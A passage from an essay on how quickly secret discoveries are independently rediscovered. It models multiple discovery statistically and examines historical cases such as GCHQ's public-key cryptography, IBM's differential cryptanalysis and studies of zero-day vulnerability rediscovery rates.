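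Simonton replied in 1986 that the mean and variance were nearly equal, so the two models made almost the same predictions. In three collections of multiples (his own, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's), the small remaining effect was positive, whereas Brannigan and Wanner's model required a negative one.

This is weaker evidence against truncation than it looks. Truncation also works by news putting people off, but news can stop many rivals without leaving much trace in the number of discoverers. If people search until someone succeeds, and others can still make the discovery independently until the news reaches them, the number of extra discoverers follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*u*, and the ratio of triplets to doublets is λ*u*/2. Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets give a λ*u* of 0.57, which would make 43 per cent of discoveries multiples. Price's model, fitted to the same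 ratio, gives 37 per cent. The two models would be hard to tell apart from a list of multiples, even though 43 per cent of possible discoveries are never made in Price's model and all of them are eventually made in the other.

Simonton found the same difficulty in six computer simulations, also published in 1986. All started from the same chance mechanism, using random numbers to decide who succeeded. He then added complications, including communication of successes and failures, the exhaustion of possible discoveries, and differences in how likely each was to succeed. The models produced the same distribution of discoverers per multiple but different numbers of "nulltons", Simonton's word for possible discoveries that nobody makes. The lists therefore cannot show whether a third of secrets would last forever or none would.

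They also don't show how long the others would last, because that depends on how quickly news spreads. If λ*u* is 0.57 and news takes a year to spread, the half-life is about 15 months. If it takes ten years, the half-life is about 12 years. Merton's cases come from several centuries, so no single spreading time could apply to all of them.

### Secrets that differ in difficulty

The Poisson distribution fits the small multiples well and the large ones badly. The table compares Merton's list with the counts expected from a Poisson distribution with μ = 1 and the same total of 264.

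| Discoverers | Merton's list | Poisson, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

Doublets and triplets make up most of the list, which is why Simonton could say that the formula accounted for almost all the variation. But the model predicts less than one discovery with six or more discoverers, and Merton counted eleven.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same excess of large multiples in four collections, each with a long tail that a Poisson distribution cannot reproduce. Three of the collections were Merton's list, a later list of Simonton's with 1,434 cases, and 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank. The fourth was drawn from citation data on 12,564 influential papers. Each had displaced the most-cited work in its own reference list, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without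 the old one. Papers that displaced the same work counted as a multiple. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reformulated Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof.

The citation method is a loose test of sameness, since two papers can replace the same source while making different discoveries. But the results agree with the other three collections, which makes the long tail fairly convincing. Li and colleagues also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but this doesn't follow from their data, which contain only discoveries that people made. The distribution of those discoveries can't show that people would have made all the others.

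Differences between problems may explain the long tail. If some problems attract fifty capable researchers and others two, the list will contain more large multiples than any single μ would produce. The same differences could also explain Simonton's slight positive contagion, because a mixture of Poisson distributions with different averages can produce the same distribution of counts as a process in which each discovery makes the next more likely.

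For secrets, such differences matter a great deal. Suppose that half of a government's secrets are easy to rediscover, with a λ of 0.5 a year, and half are hard, with a λ of 0.02. The share that survives to time *t* is

S(*t*) = ½e^(−0.5*t*) + ½e^(−0.02*t*).

About 49 per cent of the secrets survive five years, and 34 per cent survive twenty. The average λ at the start is 0.26. If every secret had that rate, 27 per cent would survive five years and fewer than 1 per cent would survive twenty. The half-life of the mixed group is 4.8 years, but its mean life is 26 years, because the hard secrets last 50 years on average.

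A survey of open research that covered only a short period would miss this. In the mixed group, others would repeat 21 per cent of the discoveries within a year. Someone who put that figure into the constant-rate formula would get a half-life of three years and expect only 1 per cent of the secrets to survive for 20 years. The estimate is reasonable for the first year or two but fails after that, because the early rediscoveries come almost entirely from the easy half.

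The overall rate of loss falls with time, although λ stays the same for each secret. After five years, easy secrets make up only 8 per cent of the survivors, and the average λ has dropped from 0.26 to 0.06. After ten years it is 0.024. A secret's survival is therefore evidence that it is hard to find.

Clancy's conclusion that important ideas have backups and most others don't implies a mixture of this kind. His rates of 2 to 3 per cent and 10 per cent a year are guesses for two kinds of idea, and their average would describe neither. A government that wants to know how long its secrets will last would do better to sort them by how many outsiders are looking for each one, if it can find that out.

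### Rates that change over time

A constant λ also implies that a problem never gets easier. Several readers of Lipton's post objected to this, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who called it obviously wrong to treat proofs by different people as independent random events. Problems often seem hopeless until other results provide the tools to solve them. Gowers gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes. Only one person solved it, but earlier work by Richard Hamilton had greatly raised the chance that someone would, and so the chance that two people would. Another reader, Andy Parrish, had already suggested a Poisson process whose rate rises as the groundwork accumulates.

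When λ changes with time, the chance of survival depends on its accumulated total:

S(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(*s*) d*s*).

Suppose λ starts at zero and rises steadily by 0.01 each year. Its total over *t* years is 0.005*t*², so S(*t*) = e^(−0.005*t*²) and the half-life is 11.8 years. The table compares this case with the two earlier examples.

| Share of secrets surviving | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
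|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, λ = 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| Mixed, λ = 0.5 and 0.02 | 49% | 41% | 34% | 27% |
| Rising, λ = 0.01*t* | 88% | 61% | 14% | 1% |

The constant and rising rates give the same result at twenty years, but the rising rate makes secrets much safer before that and more exposed afterwards. Knowing only that a secret has lasted ten years isn't enough to tell whether it has become safer. With the constant rate, its remaining half-life is 6.9 years, the same as at the start. In the mixed group it is about 34 years, and with the rising rate only about 5.

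A rising rate could also solve Lipton's puzzle. He estimated λ from the whole time a problem had been open, including any years when nobody had the means to solve it. One reader mentioned the *Entscheidungsproblem*, posed in 1928, which asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether a logical statement is provable. The reader thought nobody could have solved it before Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. Church and Turing then independently proved that no such procedure exists, in papers of 1936 and 1937. Suppose a problem stays open for 25 years but is within reach only for the last five. If λ is about 0.2 in those five years, the chance of a second proof within a year is 18 per cent instead of 4, and a hidden proof would have a half-life of 3.5 years instead of 17.

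Sometimes the change is abrupt. Another reader quoted an editors' note about a polynomial that helps mathematicians tell knots apart. In the autumn of 1984, four groups working independently sent the editors announcements of it within a few days of each other, all drawing on recent work by Vaughan Jones. The reader thought that mathematicians could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s, so they may have lacked a reason to look for it. Somebody who discovered it in 1965 and kept quiet might have been the only person to know it for nearly twenty years, until the four groups announced it.

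How long a secret lasts therefore depends partly on why its owner discovered it first. If the owner was merely the quickest to use a new tool, the duplication rate λ starts high, because everyone else now has the tool too. An owner far ahead of the field faces a low rate at first and may keep the secret until the field catches up.

The rate can also fall. Clancy suggests that as science moves on, people may become less likely to return to a discovery they missed. If λ starts at 0.1 a year and declines by a little under 10 per cent annually, its total over all future time is only 1. Others would then eventually find 63 per cent of such secrets and never find the other 37 per cent. If λ instead stayed at 0.1, others would eventually find every secret, but the two cases would be almost impossible to tell apart during the first year.

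## How long did findings that were kept back take to be found again?

When a discoverer withholds a finding, no announcement cuts short the wait for someone else to discover it. The table lists nine such waits. The date for each discovery is when somebody had the result, if a document or recollection gives that date, and otherwise when it was published.

| Finding | First found | Found again | Gap | Were others looking? |
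|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square law of electric force | Cavendish, by 1773 | Coulomb, 1785 | 12 years | Yes, a few |
| Ohm's law | Cavendish, 1781 | Ohm, 1827 | 46 years | Hardly anyone before 1800 |
| Non-Euclidean geometry | Gauss, between 1792 and 1824 | Bolyai and Lobachevsky, 1823–26 | 0 to 31 years | Many, but most hoped to rule it out |
| Fast Fourier transform | Gauss, 1805 | Cooley and Tukey, 1965 | 160 years | On and off |
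| Natural selection | Darwin, 1838 | Wallace, 1858 | 20 years | A few |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, by January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie, May 1975 | 5 years | Very few |
| RSA encryption | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | Yes, from 1976 |
| Exponential key exchange | Williamson, between 1974 and 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | Up to 2 years 4 months | Two or three people |
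| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham, Shamir and others, 1988–90 | 14 to 16 years | Yes, many |

### Results left in a drawer

Henry Cavendish, whom Merton used as an example, was a wealthy recluse who experimented on electricity in the 1770s and published little of what he found. Other scientists took forty or fifty years to rediscover most of the work, according to the Copper Development Association's *Cavendish*. When James Clerk Maxwell edited the manuscripts in 1879 as *The Electrical Researches of the Honourable Henry Cavendish*, others already had the credit for much of their contents.

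Cavendish showed that the force between two charges falls with the square of the distance but did not publish the result. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb established the same law only twelve years later, in 1785. Joseph Priestley had already suggested it in print in 1767, so the problem was well known, and a careful experimenter could study it with the instruments of the day.

Ohm's law, that the current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage across it, took much longer to be found again. Cavendish had no battery or meter, so he discharged jars of stored electricity through tubes of salt water and through his own body, and compared the shocks. Few people would have thought of this method, and even fewer would have trusted the result. Alessandro Volta announced the battery in 1800, instruments for measuring current followed in the 1820s, and Georg Ohm published the law in 1827. The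 rediscovery rate was therefore probably close to zero for the first twenty years and high by the last five. Dating the discovery to Cavendish also involves some hindsight, because Maxwell already knew Ohm's law when he recognised it in Cavendish's notes.

The longest gap in the table is between 1805, when Carl Friedrich Gauss devised a fast method for computing Fourier transforms, and 1965, when James Cooley and John Tukey published theirs. A Fourier transform breaks a series of measurements into waves of different frequencies. Computing it directly takes about *n*² multiplications for *n* measurements, whereas the fast method needs roughly *n* log₂ *n*. For 1,024 measurements, that is about ten thousand multiplications instead of a million. Gauss used his method to help calculate the orbits of asteroids. Cooley and Tukey published theirs after the physicist Richard Garwin had pressed for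 a quick way to pick out Soviet nuclear tests from seismic records.

Gauss's method was secret for only part of those 160 years. His editors published it in 1866, in Latin, and it was overlooked for the next 99 years. In *Gauss and the History of the Fast Fourier Transform* (1984), Michael Heideman, Don Johnson and Sidney Burrus also describe several partial rediscoveries, beginning in 1828 with a method for a few particular values of *n*. If that method is loosely counted as the same finding, the gap is 23 years. A faster way to process a thousand data points was little use to people who calculated by hand and seldom had more than a few dozen, so there was little pressure to find the general version until computers arrived.

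The geometry case is harder to date. Euclid assumed that through a point beside a line there is exactly one parallel to it, and for two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove this from his other assumptions. Gauss concluded that it could not be proved and that a consistent geometry was possible without it. He described some of his results in a private letter in 1824, and in another letter, in 1829, he said he feared an outcry if he published. János Bolyai told his father about his own version of such a geometry in 1823, and Nikolai Lobachevsky lectured on his in 1826. Both published within the next decade.

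When Bolyai's father sent Gauss the work, Gauss replied that to praise it would be to praise himself. He later dated his own conviction to 1792, when he was fifteen. The gap is 31 years if counted from 1792 and zero if counted from the letter of 1824. It is probably closer to zero, since a conviction is less than a worked-out geometry. It is also not quite certain that Bolyai and Lobachevsky worked independently of Gauss, because Bolyai's father was an old friend of his and Lobachevsky's teacher had once taught him. Historians have found no sign that the father or the teacher passed the idea on.

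### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had the idea of public-key cryptography about five years before anyone outside the agency. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key in advance. Every pair needed its own key, so a network of *n* people needed *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, or about half a million for a thousand people (Diffie, 1988, *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*). The British armed forces expected that every soldier would soon carry a radio. At the beginning of 1969, they asked James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, to look into the problem of distributing keys (Singh, 1999, *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*).

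Everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that secure communication needed a shared secret. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had any incentive to look for an alternative that seemed so clearly impossible. A wartime Bell Telephone report changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and then subtract it, which only that person could do. The two parties needed no common key because the recipient took part in the encryption.

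Ellis asked whether written messages could work in the same way, and proved one night in bed that they could. The proof uses three enormous look-up tables, all of which an eavesdropper may own:

1. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table to get *x*, and sends *x* openly.
2. The sender uses *x* and the message *p* to look up *z* in the second table, and sends *z* back.
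3. The recipient uses *k* and *z* to look up *p* in the third table.

The eavesdropper sees *x* and *z* but needs *k* to recover the message, and working back from *x* to *k* is impractical if the first table is large and random enough. Nobody could build tables that large, so Ellis's report, dated January 1970, showed only that such a scheme was possible in principle.

GCHQ's mathematicians then spent more than three years looking for a practical version. In September 1973 the agency hired Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had just left university. About six weeks later his mentor mentioned Ellis's problem as a curiosity, and Cocks, by his own account, solved it in half an hour. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), dated 20 November, sets out the method in about a page.

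The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends their product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N*, and transmits the remainder. With the primes 3 and 5, for example, *N* is 15, and the message 2 becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. Someone who knows the primes can recover the 2 from the 8 with a short calculation. Everyone else must first find the primes, which for large numbers was far beyond any computer of the time.

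Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, thought this was too good to be true. He looked for the flaw and found another method instead. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 21 January 1974) describes an exchange in three passes, much like sending a message back and forth in a padlocked box. The sender locks the box, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second.

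Ellis says that Williamson later found a simpler method. Both parties start with a public number *x* and a public modulus *q*. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *x*ᵃ is divided by *q*. The other chooses a secret number *b* and does the same with *x*ᵇ. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret number and again keeps the remainder after division by *q*. Both get the same result, *x*ᵃᵇ modulo *q*, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper who has seen only the two numbers sent has no known quick way to calculate it.

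Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, was the first person outside the agency known to have had the idea. In the autumn of 1974 he proposed it as a project for a computer security course, and the instructor turned it down. In Merkle's scheme, one party sends the other a million small puzzles, each hiding a different key. The second party solves one at random and uses the key inside to send back a test message, which lets the first party work out which key was chosen. An eavesdropper would have to solve half the puzzles on average. Diffie calculates that with 1980s equipment the two parties would need a few minutes and the eavesdropper about a year.

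Whitfield Diffie came to the problem while looking for a digital signature, something that anyone could check but only one person could produce. In May 1975, while working with Martin Hellman at Stanford, he realised that the same kind of mathematical function would provide both signatures and secret messages. Neither Cocks's note nor Williamson's mentions signatures, so here the rediscovery went further than the original. A year later Hellman found the exponential key exchange. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT circulated the method now called RSA. It differs from Cocks's mainly in allowing exponents other than *N*, and Ellis calls the differences superficial.

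### What each side knew

GCHQ's staff read the open journals, but the academics had no access to GCHQ's reports and, as far as anyone has shown, did not know they existed. The nearest thing to a hint came from IBM. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Diffie recalled visiting its laboratory in 1974, where Alan Konheim, who led the mathematics group, said that a secrecy order prevented him from telling Diffie very much. But Konheim suggested that he look up Hellman, because two people could work on a problem better than one. Diffie and Hellman went on to make the subject public, though Konheim had told neither of them anything about it.

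GCHQ knew by 1976 that others had found the idea, but said nothing. Williamson wanted to go public to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his superiors overruled him. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had learned of the British work by the early 1980s, and Diffie heard a rumour of it, probably from the NSA. In September 1982 he drove to Cheltenham and asked Ellis how he had invented public-key cryptography. Ellis replied that Diffie's side had done much more with it than GCHQ had. GCHQ planned to publish an account in 1984, but dropped the plan when a retired intelligence officer's memoirs embarrassed the government. It finally disclosed the work in 1997, more than twenty years after others had found the same idea.

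GCHQ claimed priority so late that its claim invites suspicion, and the security researcher Ross Anderson questioned it. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepted the claim of parallel invention. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reported that experts thought it valid. The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reported that the agency had since released two of Ellis's papers from 1970.

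The part of the claim about Williamson's simpler key exchange is less secure than the rest. His internal report is dated 10 August 1976, three months after Hellman's discovery and two months after Diffie and Hellman presented it at a conference. Ellis says that Williamson wrote the idea up much later than he thought of it, and Singh, who interviewed Williamson, places the discovery in early 1974. That may well be right, but it rests on memory, and going by the documents alone, the outsiders had the key exchange first.

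Outsiders were also faster at getting from the idea to a working method. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's note, while the RSA memorandum came 23 months after Diffie's idea. By then, John Gill had helped by suggesting exponentials to the Stanford group, and Donald Knuth by pointing out that multiplying two primes is easy while factoring the result is very hard. Cocks also succeeded quickly because he happened to know number theory, but Ellis knew little of it and could not put the problem to mathematicians outside GCHQ.

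### An attack that IBM knew about

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it for unclassified data in 1977. IBM's designers knew of a powerful way to attack such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built DES to resist it. They published the full cipher but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that, after discussions with the NSA, the team decided that giving the reasons would reveal the attack and the United States would lose an advantage over other countries.

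DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with part of the key by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then passes the result through fixed substitution tables. An attacker who follows a single message is soon lost, because the unknown key enters at every table. But suppose the attacker encrypts two messages, *a* and *b*, and follows the difference between them. For any piece of key *k*,

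(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*,

so the key drops out. The tables treat some differences unevenly. Coppersmith gives an example in which one output difference appears for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, where an even spread over the 16 possible outputs would give 2. By choosing the starting difference well, an attacker can guess how it will pass through all the rounds. Each guess is unlikely to be right, but over enough pairs some will be, and those give away bits of the key.

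IBM chose the tables so that the attack would need an impractical number of messages, about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ by a later estimate. Many outsiders took IBM's silence about the design as a sign of a hidden weakness. They worked out several of the design rules from the published tables, but not the attack the rules were meant to stop.

Researchers had been trying to break DES during this time. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) reviews more than a decade of published attempts. One, from 1985, worked only on versions of the cipher with seven rounds or fewer. Another, from 1987, needed more messages than the cipher has possible inputs. Nobody had published a way to break full DES with less than half the work of trying every key.

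The attack then appeared several times within three years. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to break FEAL, a new cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work on it the same year, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a later version of FEAL. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), Biham and Shamir applied it to versions of DES with up to fifteen rounds, and they later attacked all sixteen.

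The cipher FEAL probably explains the timing. Biham and Shamir say it prompted the first version of their attack, and it was much weaker against differences than DES. While DES was the main target, anyone who tried following differences would have made little progress, because IBM had designed DES to resist this, so using the secret helped to protect it. Outsiders found the secret soon after a cipher appeared whose designers didn't know it.

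The starting date of 1974 may be too late. If the NSA already had the technique when IBM's team found it, then IBM made the first rediscovery and the academics made the second. Nobody outside the agency can measure how long the first would have taken.

### Hydrogen bombs and bird flu

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Britain followed in 1957, China in June 1967 and France in August 1968. The gaps run from 3 to 16 years, but they are poor measures of rediscovery. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American programme, gave the Soviet Union some early thermonuclear ideas. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, and a British official apparently helped the French settle on the right design. The dates also depend on when each government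 decided to pay for a bomb. China took under three years to get from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb, and France took more than eight. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel advising the Pentagon, remarked that American and Soviet secrecy had not delayed Britain or China for long. It thought some technical information was easy to discover independently once a reasonably sophisticated group decided to try.

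A 2011 dispute over bird flu shows that a finding can be made twice before anyone decides to keep it secret. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced H5N1 viruses that could spread between ferrets and had submitted papers to journals. In December the National Security Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish only the conclusions, without the details. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this work, which lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay. At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's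 paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The two results were related but not identical, and the teams were not a random pair, since the US National Institutes of Health had funded both. Still, anyone who wanted to withhold the finding would have had to silence two laboratories on different continents, and Fouchier had already described his work at a conference. The dispute delayed publication by about half a year. That delay is little guide to how long the secret would have lasted, because the details were published before a third team had to find them independently.

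### How far can the cases be trusted?

The median gap in the table is 12 to 16 years, depending on the dates used for Gauss's geometry and the rediscovery of IBM's attack. Published twins are typically only months apart, as expected from truncation.

A single rate does not fit the table well. With a half-life of 14 years, the chance that at least one of nine secrets would last 160 years is about 1 in 300. The cases look more like a mixture of two groups. Where other people had both the means and a reason to look, the wait was roughly 2 to 20 years, and all four classified cases fall within that range. Ohm's law and the fast Fourier transform, which were found before the instruments or the demand existed, took 46 and 160 years. The two groups are easier to tell apart in hindsight. In 1970, few people at GCHQ could have told whether Ellis's idea was five or fifty years ahead of the field.

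The sample is biased in several ways, and the most serious bias makes secrets look short-lived. A classified finding enters the sample only when somebody reveals it, and agencies tend to reveal findings after others have made them. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally get permission to publish only when "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". IBM's team also kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis for 18 years and spoke up once Biham and Shamir had published it. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to answer. If the team knew of a stronger one, it had stayed secret longer than differential cryptanalysis, and it is missing from the table.

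Counting only disclosed discoveries can make the average gap between discovery and rediscovery look much shorter than it is. Suppose an agency made a hundred discoveries in 1970, outsiders took 30 years on average to find each one, and the agency admitted to a discovery only once outsiders had found it. By 2000 a historian would know of about 63 of them, with an average gap of 12.5 years. The other 37 would still be secret, and the historian would have no record of them.

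Other biases make the waits look longer than they were. History books seldom mention someone who held back a result for three months and was then beaten to it, so the shortest waits are missing too. Historians also search the papers of people like Gauss for the earliest trace of a famous idea, which may fall short of a discovery.

Using publication dates as the dates of rediscovery lengthens the gaps further. Merkle submitted his paper in August 1975, but a reviewer objected that it was outside the mainstream of cryptography, and the journal did not publish it until 1978. In *Public-Key Cryptography*, Merkle adds that he lost track of the original project proposal and found it again only in 2005. He was eight years behind Ellis by the date of publication, but less than five by the date of the proposal.

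All nine findings also became famous. Important results tend to attract more searchers, so a typical secret may hold for longer than these did. Three of the four classified cases came from one small group at GCHQ working on one problem, so they amount to fewer than four independent cases.

The sealed, dated notes that scientists deposited with academies from the seventeenth century onwards, to protect their priority, may be a fairer sample. Scientists wrote them before anyone knew which findings would become famous or be found again. Biagioli (2012), in *From ciphers to confidentiality*, notes that the French Académie des sciences claimed the right in 1860 to open unclaimed notes after a hundred years, and that many are still sealed in its archives. The sample would still lean towards short waits, because scientists who feared that a rival was close had the most reason to deposit a note.

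## How soon does someone else find a secret software flaw?

Unreported software flaws are probably the best-measured secrets. The dated files of a company that hunts for flaws include the ones nobody else has found, unlike the record of classified findings. There are thousands of flaws to count, and it is fairly easy to tell whether two people have found the same one, because both can point to the same fault in the code.

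A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a fix. The name refers to the number of days the software's maker has known about it. Criminals and intelligence agencies both use zero-days to break into computers, so an agency that finds one has a reason to keep it secret. In the United States, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it to the maker. Keeping it secret leaves everyone who runs the software exposed, including the government's own citizens, and the danger is greater if someone else is likely to find the flaw soon. The officials therefore need an estimate of the rediscovery rate, λ.

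### A private stockpile

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, drew on files from a private group of researchers code-named BUSBY. Some of the researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of the group's products. The files described 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) dating from 2002 to 2016. For each exploit, analysts searched databases, mailing lists and websites for any sign that someone else had published the flaw it used.

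By March 2016, outsiders had published 75 of the flaws and BUSBY had disclosed 8 itself. Programmers had removed another 21 from current versions of the software while rewriting the code for other reasons, and nobody had announced those flaws. As far as the analysts could tell, 79 were still secret, including 13 in products that nobody maintained any more. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

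Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis to account for the flaws that were still secret. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each year of a secret's life, it compares the number of flaws that others found with the number still secret at the start of that year. The analysis covered the 127 flaws that had a known starting date and were either still secret or published by outsiders. It excluded flaws in abandoned products.

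| Year of life | Secret at the start | Others found | Estimated share still secret at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 26 | 79% |
| 2 | 96 | 10 | 71% |
| 3 | 79 | 8 | 63% |
| 4 | 62 | 5 | 58% |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | 50% |

The number at the start of each year also falls because BUSBY found some flaws too recently for anyone to follow them further. Half of the secrets lasted more than 5.07 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.7 to 7.6 years. A quarter ended within 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. To estimate the mean, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the curve beyond their data, so they assumed that secrets end at a constant rate, λ. They estimated λ at 0.145 a year, which gives a mean life of 6.9 years.

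The study is also known for a much lower figure, its finding that outsiders have discovered about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile after a year. If that were a constant annual rate, the half-life would be about 12 years, more than twice the median life that Ablon and Bogart found in the same files.

The discrepancy comes from how they calculated the 5.7 per cent. They divided the 14 years into periods of 365 days, worked out what share of the stockpile outsiders had found in each, and took the median, which ignores how bad the worst years were. With 90-day periods the median was 0.87 per cent, and with 30-day periods it was zero, because outsiders found nothing in at least half of them. A monthly rate of zero implies that no flaw is ever found, yet outsiders had published more than a third of these. The stockpile in this calculation also included flaws in abandoned products, flaws already removed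 when code was rewritten, and flaws of uncertain status, all of which make the share look smaller. The survival analysis suits the question better, so five years is a more believable half-life than twelve.

Even five years may be too long, because the study measured the time until somebody *published* the flaw. A foreign agency that found one and kept quiet would not appear in the data. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that this kind of rediscovery most worries critics of government secrecy. The data are also biased in the other direction, because the files left out 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share, and most of those were presumably still secret.

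The security company Risk Based Security objected, in a critique published by Flashpoint, that nobody could check results from a closed dataset and that 5.7 per cent seemed far too low. Ablon and Bogart had warned against applying their results to dissimilar collections of flaws. They thought BUSBY's files resembled what a sophisticated government might hold, but they had only one supplier's word for this.

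### Flaws that two people reported

In *Taking Stock*, a Harvard group (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) took the opposite approach and counted public reports. A software maker usually needs time to fix a reported flaw, and other people may report the same flaw in the meantime. The group collected these duplicate reports for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers, the Android phone operating system, and OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use.

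Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) summarises the first version, which appeared in July 2017 and covered more than 4,300 flaws. That version found that between 15 and 20 per cent of the flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. At a constant rate, a secret flaw would have a half-life of three to four years. The abstract also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had then found.

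The security researcher Dave Aitel checked the data almost at once. The Chrome records listed duplicates for 468 of 3,397 flaws, but Aitel reported on the blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) that most of these duplicates came from Google's own automated testing. Google runs programs called fuzzers, which feed junk data to software until it crashes. One fuzzer can hit the same flaw repeatedly, and the database had labelled the repeats as duplicates. Aitel thought only about 45 of the 468 were genuine, or 1.3 per cent of all the flaws. Another post on CyberSecPolitics argued that experienced vulnerability researchers would find 5 per cent a year plausible, but would suspect a data error if told 20 per cent.

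Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted two mistakes before the end of the month. They had trusted the labels in the Chrome database, and they had applied their rates to the National Security Agency's stockpile without knowing what kinds of flaws it held. The revised study, published in October, dropped the claim about the agency. It counted a duplicate only when two different parties had reported the flaw, and for Chrome it included only the version that most people use. This reduced the sample to 2,679 flaws.

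| Software | Serious flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Aitel had dismissed a 15 per cent rate before these numbers came out. CyberSecPolitics attributed it to "fuzzers, fuzzers, and more fuzzers". The revised study still counts a flaw as rediscovered if both Google's fuzzers and an outsider found it. Herr and colleagues defended this by arguing that attackers can run fuzzers too. They are right as far as secrecy is concerned, because the second finder knows about the flaw whatever tool they used.

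Aitel's estimate of 45 also looks too low, because it includes only flaws numbered in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Some genuine rediscoveries were of flaws that never got a number. Herr and colleagues describe an unnumbered Chrome flaw that two outsiders reported ten days apart in December 2010.

Record-keeping can also make rediscovery look rarer than it is. Heartbleed, the best-known rediscovery, had been in OpenSSL for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security company independently found it within days of each other in 2014. It is missing from the duplicates because OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

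It is harder to know how independent the finders were. Several of the Android duplicates involve a component called Stagefright, which became famous in 2015 when a security company announced serious flaws in it, giving other researchers good reason to look there. People told Ablon and Bogart that researchers commonly follow each other in this way, and one compared it to children's soccer, where everybody runs after the ball. Some of Android's 21.9 per cent therefore probably reflects a public hint about where to search, which an agency that keeps a flaw secret does not give.

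### How far apart are the two studies?

The table shows the main results as half-lives, calculated with the constant-rate formula. The figure for the survival analysis uses Ablon and Bogart's fitted rate, which gives a slightly shorter half-life than the median they observed.

| Estimate | λ per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, 5.7% a year | 0.059 | 12 years |
| Ablon and Bogart, survival analysis | 0.145 | 4.8 years |
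| Herr and colleagues, first version, 15–20% in a year | 0.16–0.22 | 3–4 years |
| Herr and colleagues, revised, 12.7% in a year | 0.14 | 5.1 years |
| The same, if the window is three months | 0.54 | 1.3 years |

In 2017 the dispute was over whether the rediscovery rate was 5.7 per cent or closer to 15 or 20 per cent. The two studies now appear to agree on about five years, after the Harvard group's corrections and with survival analysis used in place of the median.

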